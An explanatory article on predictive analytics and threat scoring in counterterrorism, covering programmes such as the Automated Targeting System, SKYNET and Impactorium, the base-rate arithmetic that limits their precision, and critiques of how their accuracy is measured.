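# Predictive analytics and threat scoring in counterterrorism, and how far they are automated

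## What is threat scoring in counterterrorism, and how did it begin?

Threat scoring in counterterrorism is the use of software to rank people, messages and tips by how likely they are to be linked to terrorism. Police forces, intelligence services, border agencies and armed forces feed it records such as airline bookings, phone contacts, social media posts and old case files, and use the results to decide where to look first. Most well-known programmes began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although US airlines have used software to pick passengers for extra screening since 1998.

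In June 2003 a Jordanian named Ra'ed al-Banna landed at Chicago's O'Hare airport with a genuine passport and a valid visa. The Department of Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System, which compares travellers' bookings with government records, flagged him for a closer look, according to a speech published by the department (2006). An officer interviewed him, found his answers inconsistent and sent him back to Jordan. In February 2005 he drove a car bomb into a crowd of police recruits in Hilla, Iraq, killing 132 people by the department's count. Officials have cited the case ever since as a success for the system.

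Other accounts make it less clear what the software did. For *The Man Turned Away*, Buchen interviewed the border officer, who had been questioning dozens of passengers picked out on "pre-flight intelligence". The officer removed al-Banna because he admitted having worked in Los Angeles without permission, and Buchen found no indication that he had come to carry out an attack. Government Executive's *DHS traveler screening system under fire from privacy advocates* (2007) reports instead that an officer picked al-Banna out first and then ran his data through the system. Jim Harper, a critic writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggested that the software may have marked al-Banna as someone likely to overstay a visa rather than as a terrorist. The public record does not settle the matter. The case raises two questions that are central to arguments about threat scoring,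 namely what the software decides and who can check it.

### The basic terms

Threat scoring usually begins with data fusion, which means joining records from different sources that describe the same person, place or event. If a phone number in an airline booking also appears in a terrorism file, fusion links the two records. Predictive analytics uses patterns in past data to estimate how likely something unknown or future is. For example, software might use thousands of old tips to estimate whether a new one deserves a follow-up. The estimate may take the form of a threat score, a number or rank that expresses how likely a person, message or tip is to matter to counterterrorism. If the score is above a set threshold, the system raises a flag to signal that the person or item should get attention. If one tip scores 0.8 and another 0.1, a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags only the first.

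Link analysis starts from a known suspect and follows that person's contacts. A pattern-based search starts without a suspect and scans many people for behaviour that resembles a profile, such as paying cash for a one-way ticket shortly before departure.

In human review, a person examines a flag before anyone acts on it, as in the interview at O'Hare. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. For example, an officer might refuse entry to a flagged traveller without asking what caused the flag.

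The remaining terms measure how good the flags are. Suppose 10,000 people pass through a system and 10 of them are planning attacks. The base rate, the share of people screened whom the system is meant to find, is 0.1 per cent. Suppose the system flags 8 of the 10 planners and 100 of the 9,990 harmless people.

False-positive rate = harmless people flagged ÷ all harmless people

Precision = true cases flagged ÷ everyone flagged

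The false-positive rate here is about 1 per cent (100 of 9,990), and the precision is about 7 per cent (8 of 108). The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a true case than a harmless one, is about 80. The same system can look excellent by its false-positive rate and poor by its precision, and the gap widens as attackers become rarer.

### What gets scored

Agencies score four different kinds of thing, and the amount of suspicion that exists before the software runs varies a great deal among them.

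| What gets scored | One example | What officials have to go on beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and tips | The FBI's Threat Intake Processing System | Somebody has reported something, or a post has been directed to the FBI |
| Travellers | The Automated Targeting System at US borders | The person has booked a journey |
| People already under investigation | TRAP-18, a framework for professional assessors | Police or intelligence officers already have a concern |
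| Whole populations | The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, China | The person lives in the region |

The FBI's software scores tips using the text of electronic messages and summaries of phone calls. The score is the probability that a tip has "lead value", for instance that it will produce a referral to another agency or that it contains a threat to life, according to government documents quoted in FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*. The tips with the highest priority go first in the queue for human review, according to the Department of Justice's inventory of AI uses. By 2026 every tip was receiving such a score, the bureau's director, Kash Patel, wrote in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI*.

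FBI officials say that a person assesses every tip. Social media posts, however, go forward for review only if they are above a threshold. In a 2019 email that FedScoop obtained, an FBI computer specialist discussed two tips that the new procedure would have closed and warned colleagues, "I don't want you to expect the algorithm will catch everything."

Whether travellers receive a score at all is disputed. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Targeting System* (2007) states that the passenger part of the system, unlike the part for cargo, "does not use a score". The passenger part compares each traveller with watch lists and with patterns of suspicious activity drawn from past investigations. By that account, the system flagged al-Banna without giving him a score. Yet the same document refers elsewhere to an individual's "risk assessment score",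 and Harper complained at the time that no outsider knew how officials arrived at the risk score. The difference matters to anyone evaluating the system, because a score has a threshold that officials can raise or lower, whereas a simple rule either matches or does not.

TRAP-18 is a list of eighteen items that a trained assessor works through for one person. Eight are warning behaviours that suggest preparation for an attack, and ten are longer-standing characteristics. Though it is not software, it is also used to rank concern, among people for whom the base rate should be far higher than in the general public.

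The Xinjiang platform is at the other extreme. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Apparently, the platform flagged most of them and officials then evaluated them. One woman, "Ms. T", was detained for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, down to the second. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister.

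The list gives little support to the Chinese authorities' claim that such technology targets criminals "with precision". About 10 per cent of the entries give terrorism or extremism as the reason for detention, and even in those cases the authorities alleged no act of violence. The list came from an anonymous source, but Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names on it as those of close relatives, and two outside experts judged it authentic.

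### The programmes after September 2001

The early American programmes grew out of a reconstruction of the links between the nineteen September 11 hijackers. Two of them were already on a watch list when they bought their tickets. According to a 2006 Department of Homeland Security speech, shared addresses connected those two to three more hijackers, a frequent-flyer number to another, and a shared phone number to five others, for a total of eleven. This was link analysis done in hindsight, when investigators already knew who the hijackers were.

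The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched Total Information Awareness in 2002. It was based on the premise that terrorists must make transactions to prepare an attack, such as applying for visas, renting cars and buying chemicals, and that these form a detectable pattern. According to the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the plan was to analyse transactions in bulk, find the suspicious patterns, and only then identify the people behind them for ordinary investigation. Private companies held most of the data, which could have covered the daily lives of most Americans.

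After a public outcry and the program's renaming to Terrorism Information Awareness, Congress cut off its funding in September 2003 and closed the DARPA office that ran it. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) immediately pointed out that comparable government research was continuing. The ban exempted counterterrorism work in foreign intelligence. Much of the research moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The projects got new names but often kept the same contracts. The National Research Council judged that Congress had pushed the work out of public view and freed it from the legal restrictions that had applied to it. Research on privacy safeguards lost its funding.

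Seisint, a private database firm in Florida, produced the most literal terrorism score of the period. Its "high terrorist factor" combined age, gender, ethnicity, credit history, licence records, links to suspect addresses and "investigational data". Seisint gave federal and Florida agencies the 120,000 names with the highest scores, according to an Associated Press report carried by CBS News as *Privacy Backers Eye Matrix's Power*. It told officials that five of the top 80 were September 11 hijackers, that 45 were or might already be under investigation, and that the FBI had not known of the other 30. It also claimed dozens of arrests but gave no details.

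The five hijackers' high scores are weak evidence that the formula could identify future terrorists. Seisint developed it after the September 11 attacks, and a Justice Department adviser praised it for singling out characteristics of the men who had carried them out. The scores show that the formula fitted a known case, which is much easier than finding the next one. A Florida police official, Phil Ramer, later called the method "really specific to 9/11".

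The score helped Seisint win the contract for MATRIX, a project launched in 2002 to let several states search one another's police and public records. Officials insisted that they had left the scoring out of the finished system, largely because of privacy concerns, but when the Associated Press asked for documents confirming this, Florida's police could find none. The DHS Privacy Office's *MATRIX Report* (2006) denied that the project had been data mining and did not discuss the list of 120,000. It reported that only 2.6 per cent of the cases investigated with MATRIX concerned terrorism. Four of the original thirteen states remained when the shared system closed in April 2005. The Privacy Office blamed the closure largely on the lack of a full privacy policy from the start. Florida and Ohio kept the search software for their own data.

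CAPPS II would have scored every airline passenger. Its predecessor, CAPPS, ran in the airlines' reservation systems, checked bookings against set rules and a watch list, and sent an estimated 15 per cent of passengers to extra screening. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004), an audit for Congress, describes the plan for its replacement. Passengers would give their name, address, phone number and date of birth, and commercial data firms would return a score for how likely these details were to be authentic. The government would then search its own databases, including classified intelligence, and rate each passenger an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable risk. Passengers rated unknown would face more checks, and those rated unacceptable would be refused a boarding pass and reported to the police. Officials expected to select only 1 to 3 per cent of passengers.

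By January 2004 the Transportation Security Administration had fully addressed one of the eight issues Congress raised. It had not established that the databases were accurate or given passengers a way to appeal. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the government abandoned the plan that July, citing privacy. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2005) dates the cancellation to August and attributes it to "a variety of delays and challenges". The successor, Secure Flight, had the narrower core task of matching passengers' names against the government's watch list.

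So privacy, politics and poor management explain most of what happened to these programmes. Apart from Ramer's remark, the officials involved did not say that the predictions had failed, and the reasons they gave do not show whether the predictions would have worked.

The Automated Targeting System lasted longer than all of them. It began as a tool for screening cargo. The department had used it on travellers for years before publishing a privacy notice about that use in November 2006. By then Congress had barred the department from spending money on algorithms that assign risk to passengers who are not on a watch list. Officials replied that the ban applied to other programmes, Government Executive reported. The system later took on some of the role planned for CAPPS II. By 2017 the border agency had extended the system's risk assessments to Secure Flight's passenger data, according to a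 summary in *Automated Targeting System*, a page by the privacy group EPIC.

### Why lone actors pushed services towards prediction

A lone actor is someone who plans and carries out an attack without direction or material help from a group. Anders Behring Breivik, who committed the bombing and mass shooting in Norway in July 2011, is a standard example. Altay, Baykal-Gürsoy and Hemmer (2020), in *Behavior Associations in Lone-Actor Terrorists*, note that scholars disagree about whether to include pairs, trios or members of extremist organisations. They include pairs. The EU-funded PRIME project, in its *Final Report Summary*, settled on people "acting largely alone".

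Lone actors carry out a few hundred of the roughly 7,000 to 10,000 terrorist attacks worldwide each year, according to figures in HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*. In Western countries, however, they have carried out 93 per cent of fatal attacks since 2021, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *GTI 2026 Press Release* (2026). Lone-actor attacks are still rare in absolute terms. The PRIME project looked for cases in the United States, Europe and Israel between 1990 and 2015 and found 125 with enough information to study.

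Older counterterrorism methods work only when at least two people are involved. An informer needs a group to join, and a wiretap needs a conversation to pick up. Link analysis has the same limitation. The hijackers' bookings could be linked through shared addresses and phone numbers, but someone who plans alone may share nothing with any known suspect.

Many lone actors radicalise through exchanges on the internet and air their opinions there before they act. Some also reveal their intention to other people, which researchers call leakage. Altay and colleagues treat leakage, online or offline, as a sign that preparation has begun. They note that search engines do not reach some of this material, but think police can trace most of it. A classmate or relative who hears a remark may also call a tip line, which is where the FBI uses scoring.

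Searching text and behaviour for warning signs is an obvious step for a service in this position, and Israel's programmes against lone attackers took it much further than a tip line does. But many more people show these signs than carry out attacks. Altay and colleagues stress that most people with extremist views pose no security threat. A search broad enough to catch an attacker will therefore also pick up many people who pose no threat.

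## How is data about a person turned into a score?

The software scores a set of records, such as a month of phone calls or a year of forum posts. Someone must first collect the records, match those that belong to the same person and choose which features to measure. In many systems, someone then finds labelled examples, meaning past cases with a known answer, and trains the software on them. The software then scores everyone else and flags each person whose score crosses a threshold.

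The fullest public account of these steps concerns SKYNET, a programme in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda's couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two slide decks about it, which The Intercept published. *SKYNET* (2015) is an overview of the programme, and a second *SKYNET* deck (2015) contains the results of an experiment from June 2012.

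### Collecting and matching records

SKYNET's data came from Pakistan's main phone companies, though the slides do not show the technical means of collection. The records covered who called whom, when, and where each phone was, but not what was said. The data collected limits who can be scored. For example, if a courier left the phone at home, SKYNET would have had no record of that trip.

Matching comes next, and names are a poor basis for it. In 2011 a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car on credit and told him he appeared on a government "terrorist list". The name on the list was only similar to his, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The credit agency TransUnion had been checking customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious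 criminals. Its software compared only first and last names, according to a case summary from the law firm Severson & Werson. The lawsuit that followed covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their credit files.

The usual protection against this kind of error is to match on a second field, such as date of birth. Without it, one wrong match feeds false data about the person into every later step. The consequences can go well beyond a car loan, since US federal agencies use the terrorist watch list in screening and vetting decisions (GAO, 2025).

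Phone numbers are easier to match than names, but a number identifies a phone, which several people may share. The NSA's SKYNET program scored "selectors", the agency's word for phone numbers and similar identifiers. Working out who was carrying a phone was a separate task.

### Choosing features and following links

A feature is anything in the records that software can measure. SKYNET's analysts looked for phones that saw little use and only received calls, phones that often went dead, and owners who kept swapping SIM cards or handsets. They also measured travel, including overnight trips, airport visits and journeys on particular days of the week. Many of these features have innocent explanations. A phone trader often swaps handsets, and a phone goes dead when there is no electricity to charge it. One feature alone is therefore weak evidence, and the score depends on how several combine.

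Link analysis adds features that describe a person's connections. It treats each phone as a point and each call as a line joining two points. A phone that a suspect has called is one "hop" away, and a phone that has been in contact with that one is two hops away. SKYNET's analysts searched for travellers "one or two hops" from a suspect or from a number already under targeted collection. They also searched for pairs who travelled together, called "sidekicks", and for phones that used the same mast as a possible courier at the time of a possible meeting.

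The number of people linked to a suspect grows quickly with each hop. If every phone has 50 contacts, two hops can reach 2,500 phones, and some of the links will run through a pharmacy or taxi firm that connects strangers. Shared journeys can also link strangers, because two people on the same road at the same hour may never have met. NSA notes on travel analysis, posted online by the ACLU (2013), a US civil liberties group, suggest using chains of calls to help distinguish people who travel together from those who just make similar journeys.

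A lone actor may have no such links, so the software has to work from what the person does or writes. An expert can decide how much each sign counts, or the software can learn this from examples.

### Weights set by hand: the Impactorium prototype

Impactorium is a data fusion prototype from FOI, the Swedish Defence Research Agency. *Harvesting and analysis of weak signals for detecting lone wolf terrorists* (Brynielsson, Horndahl, Johansson et al., 2013) explains how it might help find lone attackers through "weak signals", online traces that mean little individually but may mean more together.

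The search begins with well-known extremist websites. A program follows their links, keeps pages that contain enough words from a preset list, and extracts user names and posts from the forums it finds. For each user name the system sets up a model of the hypothesis that this person is a potential lone attacker. The model divides the hypothesis into intent, capability and opportunity, and then divides each of these into signs that an analyst or a program can look for. Brynielsson and colleagues concentrate on five signs of intent:

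- activity on a radical website
- radical language in posts
- leakage, such as announcing an attack
- identification with a warrior role, an earlier attacker or a cause
- fixation on a person or an issue

Simple text analysis could detect some of these. For leakage, the program would search for a phrase of intention, such as "am going to", alongside a violent verb. A dictionary of synonyms would let it recognise "slaughter" even if its list of violent verbs contained only "massacre". For fixation, it would compare how often one user mentions a person or group with how often other users do. The researchers concede that jokes and irony would cause false alarms. They expect an acceptable number if the search is limited to sites already known for violent extremism, but they report no measurements.

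One person may write under several names. To combine the signals from these accounts, the researchers compare the spelling of user names, writing style, the times of posts and the people each user talks to. An analyst can also add information from outside the internet to the same model, such as a report from customs officers that somebody has bought a large amount of fertiliser.

The system then combines the signs into one number. If a user shows two of the five signs, and each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, the average is 0.4, the highest value is 1 and the lowest is 0. Impactorium can use any of these three as the score, or a weighted sum. When the score passes a threshold, the system can alert an analyst, who also gets a ranked list of users to look at more closely. The same posts could put someone at the top of that list or leave them off it, depending on how the signs are combined.

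Brynielsson and colleagues considered a statistical model that would capture how the signs depend on one another, but rejected it for now because nobody had studied those relationships. They describe their tools as research suggestions, not a working system. They had tested the method for matching user names, but detecting fixation was still only a plan. Several of their illustrations come from Breivik's manifesto and photographs, so, like Seisint's score for the September 11 hijackers, they show that the signs fit an already known attacker. The article is good evidence of how such a system would work, but it contains no test of whether the system would find future attackers.

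The researchers also rule out full automation. They think a human analyst should always check why the system flagged someone, and that this check makes more false positives acceptable than in a fully automatic system.

### Weights learned from examples

Software can instead learn the weights, but it needs labelled examples of people it should find and people it should ignore. Very few terrorists have been identified and can serve as examples, and those the authorities have missed may behave differently.

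Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gave an example in a talk of how a model can test well and still fail (Grossman, 2017). Someone uses half of a data set to work out how height relates to weight, and the result predicts the other half well. It fails on new people because all the original data came from Hong Kong schoolchildren who had volunteered. Testing on the second half could not reveal the problem because that half came from the same group of children.

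During training, the software works out which features separate the two groups. SKYNET's best results came from a method called a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a label, such as "courier" or "not courier". The first question might be whether a phone used more than 40 masts last month, and the next whether nearly all its calls were incoming. The software chooses the questions itself, by trying a large number and keeping those that best separate the labelled couriers' phones from the others.

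A single tree easily learns coincidences in its training examples, such as a petrol station where all the known couriers happened to stop. A random forest reduces this risk by growing each tree from a different random subset of the training data and averaging the trees' predictions, according to Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet*. If 400 out of 500 trees classify a phone as a courier's, it scores 0.8. This score is safer to read as a rank than as an 80 per cent chance that the phone's owner is a courier, because the analysts decided how many couriers to include in the training sample.

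Scoring is then quick because the software only has to run each new phone through the finished trees. People still choose the threshold. Lowering it catches more couriers but also flags more harmless people. The choice often depends as much on how many flags the staff can handle as on any theory of risk. *GHOSTMACHINE*, another set of NSA slides published by The Intercept, reports that analysts often end up with too many identifiers of "possible interest". It proposes ranking them by behaviour and using "highly adjustable thresholds" to decide which ones to follow up.

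### SKYNET's search for couriers

In the 2012 experiment, analysts tested whether the NSA could start from a handful of couriers' phones and find others that "behave similarly". They deliberately left out chains of calls from known suspects, so the search was purely pattern-based, although the wider programme also used link analysis. The search covered about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, and the analysts described each one using 80 features.

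The analysts had seven phones belonging to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. They held out each courier's phone in turn, trained the software on the other six, and checked how high the held-out phone scored.

Their first method averaged the couriers' features into one typical profile and scored other phones by how closely they matched it. With a threshold low enough to catch half the couriers, it also flagged between 20 and 43 per cent of the random phones, depending on which features it used. The random forest cut that to 0.18 per cent.

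To get more training data, the analysts then searched the NSA's intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the phone numbers they found, and kept those of mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these lowered the false-positive rate to 0.008 per cent, again with half the couriers missed. The following results come from the ACLU's copy of the slides.

| Method | False-positive rate when half the couriers are missed | Phones in the top 500 already under targeted collection | Phones in the top 100 already under targeted collection |
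|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 0.64 (expected) | 0.13 (expected) |
| Typical courier profile | 20–43% | no figure | no figure |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

These percentages look tiny until one applies them to the whole population.

55,000,000 × 0.18% = 99,000 phones

55,000,000 × 0.008% = 4,400 phones

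Because couriers are so rare, almost all of these phones would belong to people who are not couriers. The figures show what would happen if the NSA flagged every phone above a threshold that catches half the couriers. The slides don't indicate that it did so. The analysts looked at the top of the list, where 21 of the 500 highest scorers were already under targeted collection. Random selection would have produced fewer than one, and the analysts concluded they were "on the right track".

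The 21 phones are evidence that the ranking was better than chance, but weaker evidence that it found couriers. The NSA might have been collecting from a phone for many reasons, and the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides also do not make clear whether the count excludes the phones from the intelligence reports. If it does not, some of the 21 may have been used to train the software. The status of the other 479 is unknown.

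The low error rates also rest on very little data. With seven couriers, catching "half" means catching three or four, and a single phone changes the detection rate by 14 percentage points. A rate of 0.008 per cent is eight of the 100,000 random phones. One of the analysts' measures, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse with the extra training data, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. It is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's position in the ranking, so it is higher when couriers rank nearer the top.

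### The journalist at the top of the list

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide about him includes a terrorist watch-list number, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and lists Al Jazeera as his employer. Zaidan "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015) that he belonged to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and said that meeting important people in the region was a normal part of his job.

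The accusation against Zaidan probably did not originate with SKYNET. As The Intercept pointed out, his watch-list number suggests that the government had a file on him before the software scored him. The slides contain no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it.

If the NSA wanted to find people in touch with al-Qaeda, Zaidan's score was a success. As a way of identifying the group's members, it was a serious failure if his account is true. The software was trained to find people who travel and use their phones like couriers, and Zaidan may well have done so. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette recording of bin Laden, and two years later somebody left another tape at his office gate. Phone metadata can show a trip to a meeting, but not whether the traveller is a courier or a journalist.

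### The dispute over the method and its use

In 2016 Ars Technica, a technology news site, published the best-known criticism of SKYNET. Ball told the site that the NSA's methods were "ridiculously optimistic". He told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm. He objected that the training data were too few and unrepresentative and that the validation was inadequate. According to TechRaptor, he doubted that the classifier worked at all, because a handful of known cases was too few to train a good model of the target.

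The objection about representativeness is hard to answer because all seven couriers worked for al-Qaeda's senior leadership and may have used similar routes and taken similar precautions. If so, recognising the seventh from the other six would be much easier than recognising a courier from another network, just as the Hong Kong model would do well on one more Hong Kong schoolchild. The extra phones make this worse. The analysts had kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, so software trained on them will learn to treat travel as important.

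Ball said, in remarks carried by Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?*, that the NSA's assessment was worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing. According to the slides, analysts held each courier out of the training data before scoring it, which largely resolves this concern for the couriers. The slides do not establish whether the 100,000 random phones were also held out. If the software had been trained on those phones with the label "not a courier", it would tend to score them low, and the measured false-positive rate would be lower than the rate for the remaining millions of phones.

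Errors of this type are common enough to take seriously. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, a case study hosted at Princeton University, examined four papers that claimed good results in predicting civil wars with random forests and similar methods. All four had trained their models on information that should have been excluded, and their main findings did not hold up after correction.

Ars Technica wrote that the NSA's scoring "may have" mislabelled thousands of innocent people, "possibly resulting in their untimely demise". It inferred how the NSA used the scores from the general aims of the US government in Pakistan, where drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004. It also cited Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, who had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

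The slides do not show that anyone was killed because of a SKYNET score. The experiment's last slide describes the results as preliminary and says "much remains" to be done. The overview lists courier models among other techniques, and according to one of its last slides, a "human in the loop" is needed to analyse the travel reports and set priorities. Another reason to doubt that scores led directly to strikes is that couriers are useful for finding other people, as when the CIA found bin Laden by tracking one.

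Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise told SC Magazine that the algorithm more likely advised analysts, who made the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* takes a similar view, that metadata analysis was probably one of several sources behind a decision to strike. Both are educated guesses, and Just Security adds that nobody can know how much weight the results carried unless the drone programme is more open. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that the NSA may have refined or dropped the method after 2012.

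For now, it seems more plausible that the score is advisory. It can still do harm, because an analyst may examine a person's phone next because of a high rank, and view that person as more suspicious from the start.

### What language models add

SKYNET worked with numbers, and Impactorium's planned text analysis relied largely on word lists. The Swedish researchers worried about irony and proposed machine translation as a cheap way to cover several languages, though it would be less precise. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do more with text than word lists can. They can translate a post, take the surrounding conversation into account and summarise a long thread. Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, has worked on its own language model.

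Such a model can also let analysts search fused data without writing a database query. An analyst could ask in ordinary words which travellers from Peshawar met in Lahore in March, and the model would turn the question into a search. The answer would still depend on whether the system had matched records to the right people. If it has merged two people with similar names, the model may produce a fluent summary of a person who does not exist. The model may also add a detail that is in none of the records. Improving how well a model reads text does not increase the number of known attackers it can learn from, so Ball's objection to SKYNET's training data would apply here too.

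Outsiders cannot easily tell what part a language model played in a particular decision, and public debate can easily get it wrong. On 28 February 2026, US forces struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing between 175 and 180 people, most of them young girls. Within days, press coverage centred on Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Baker (2026) argues in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* that language models had nothing to do with the targeting, and that choices people made over many years caused the strike.

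## Can the few people who will attack be picked out in advance?

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, and 50 of them will carry out a terrorist attack in the coming year. A programme scores everyone and flags 90 per cent of the future attackers and only 0.1 per cent of the harmless people. It would flag 45 future attackers and about 50,000 harmless people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

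This result follows from how rare attackers are, not from how the software works, so an experienced officer with the same error rates would do no better.

### How a flag changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, generalizes the calculation. It is easiest to use with odds, which here compare the number of people who will attack with the number who will not. Before anyone is flagged, the odds are 50 to 49,999,950, or about one to a million.

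The test flags 90 per cent of attackers but only 0.1 per cent of harmless people. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a person is an attacker by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900, the test's likelihood ratio.

Odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 900 ≈ 1 ÷ 1,100

Precision = odds after a flag ÷ (1 + odds after a flag) ≈ 0.09%

For half the flags to be right, the test needs a likelihood ratio of nearly one million. A test that caught 90 per cent of the attackers could then wrongly flag only about 45 people in the whole country. Nearly all the improvement has to come from flagging fewer harmless people, because flagging all 50 attackers would raise the ratio only from 900 to 1,000.

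### Starting from people whom others have reported

Now suppose the programme scores only 3,000 people whom teachers, relatives or police officers have referred, and that 3 of them will attack. Before the test, the odds that any one of them will attack are 1 to 999. The same test now flags, on average, 2.7 attackers and 3 harmless people, so about 47 per cent of the people it flags will attack. With a weaker test that has a likelihood ratio of 5, the figure would be only about 0.5 per cent.

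| Group screened | Precision with a likelihood ratio of 5 | Precision with a likelihood ratio of 900 | Ratio needed to be right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million adults, 50 attackers | 0.0005% | 0.09% | about 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 referred people, 3 attackers | 0.5% | 47% | 999 |

In the second row, the people who made the referrals raised the odds of finding an attacker a thousandfold before the software ran, which is more than the software added. But if the 3,000 come from the same country of 50 million, nobody referred the other 47 future attackers, and software that scores only referrals cannot find them.

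Screening in stages seems to make attackers easier to pick out, because each stage multiplies the odds that a flagged person is an attacker. Suppose two tests each catch 90 per cent of attackers and flag 1 per cent of harmless people, which gives each test a likelihood ratio of 90. If their errors are independent, the people flagged by both tests will include 81 per cent of attackers but only 0.01 per cent of harmless people, a combined likelihood ratio of 8,100.

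The errors are often correlated. A novelist researching a bomb plot may read extremist forums and buy books on explosives, so a browsing test and a purchase test would both flag the same harmless person. If the second test flags exactly the people the first one did, it adds nothing and the ratio stays at 90.

The 47 per cent figure rests on the same assumption. If a teacher refers a pupil over a violent post and the software then scores that post, the score partly repeats the evidence behind the referral. The software's likelihood ratio among referred people could be far below 900, since all of them already looked suspicious to whoever referred them. An agency can find the true value only by measuring each stage on the people who reach it.

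### Evidence from pretrial detention

American courts use scores to help decide whether to hold defendants before trial, and these tools have better evidence behind them than terrorism scores because police records show which released defendants officers later arrest. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, uses Bayes' rule to work out how good such a tool has to be. If π is the base rate and α is the precision a court wants, then

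likelihood ratio ≥ [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π]

In most places, police rearrest between 2 and 5 per cent of released defendants for a violent felony. A tool's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it labels people "high risk" if they go on to offend than if they don't. At a base rate of 3 per cent, a tool needs a ratio of at least 32 for that label to be right half the time, and at 1 per cent it needs 99. Pollanen puts the ratios of current tools at about 2 to 6. The most direct evidence is a data set of 4,743 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where the COMPAS tool had a ratio of 4.3. With that ratio and a base rate of 3 per cent, about 12 per cent of the "high risk" labels would be right. The rest of the range is less certain, because most validation studies report how well a tool ranks people but not how often its "high risk" label is right.

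Developers often respond to a poor score by rescaling it. If a tool gives people a 60 per cent risk and only 10 per cent of them offend, the developer can relabel the 60 as 10. This makes the number more accurate but keeps everyone in the same order, so a threshold at the corresponding point flags the same people and has the same likelihood ratio. Raising the threshold can improve the ratio, but the tool then misses more of the people who will offend.

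Pollanen's formula applies unchanged to terrorism, though the base rate in a general population would be thousands of times lower. The ratios of 2 to 6 carry over less easily, because they come from tools that rely mostly on criminal records, and terrorism scores may use better or worse evidence.

Pollanen also describes a "surveillance ceiling", a limit on how precise a score can be for heavily policed groups. In the model, two groups have the same rate of violence. A tool counts risk markers, such as past arrests, and flags anyone who has enough of them. People who will offend have as many markers in one group as in the other, but harmless people have more markers in the heavily policed group because the police have paid them more attention. The tool therefore flags harmless people in that group more often, which lowers the highest precision it can reach there.

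In Pollanen's worked example, each of ten markers applies to 15 per cent of the harmless people in one group and 35 per cent in the other. At a base rate of 3 per cent, 64 per cent of the tool's flags are correct in the first group and 11 per cent in the second. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the likelihood ratio of 57 in the first group is far above anything Pollanen reports for a real tool.

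The result depends on the assumptions in the formal proof, which treats the markers as independent and counts them equally, while real tools may weight them. If heavier policing also adds markers to the records of people who do offend, the gap narrows, in one variant from about sixfold to fivefold. In the Florida data, Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false-positive rate, which fits the idea but does not prove that policing caused the difference. A terrorism score that counted earlier border stops could have the same flaw if officers had stopped one community more often, though Pollanen did not study that case.

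### Why published accuracy figures mislead

Researchers who study extremist text and behaviour often report accuracy above 80 or 90 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to precision in use, mainly because the researchers test on datasets in which terrorists are common.

QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, built a classifier meant to detect from people's online statements whether they are likely to become involved in terrorism. Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, report that it detected terrorism 97 per cent of the time. They tested it on 839 Wikiquote quotations by 48 people. Three raters had labelled 28 of the quotations as terrorist. The classifier correctly classified 95 per cent of the others, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 19.

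Even in this collection, where one quotation in 30 is terrorist, those rates imply about 27 correct flags and 41 wrong ones. If one statement in a million were terrorist, about one flag in 50,000 would be correct. The 97 per cent figure also rests on only 28 examples, so one more miss would lower it by almost four points.

The choice of speakers probably made the task easier. British and EU politicians stood in for the general population, and the words most typical of their category concerned UK politics, whereas ordinary people swear, joke and quote song lyrics. Lane and colleagues classified each quotation with a model that had not been trained on it, but they do not mention separating speakers in the same way. The model may therefore have been trained on other statements by the same person and learned that person's style or favourite subjects.

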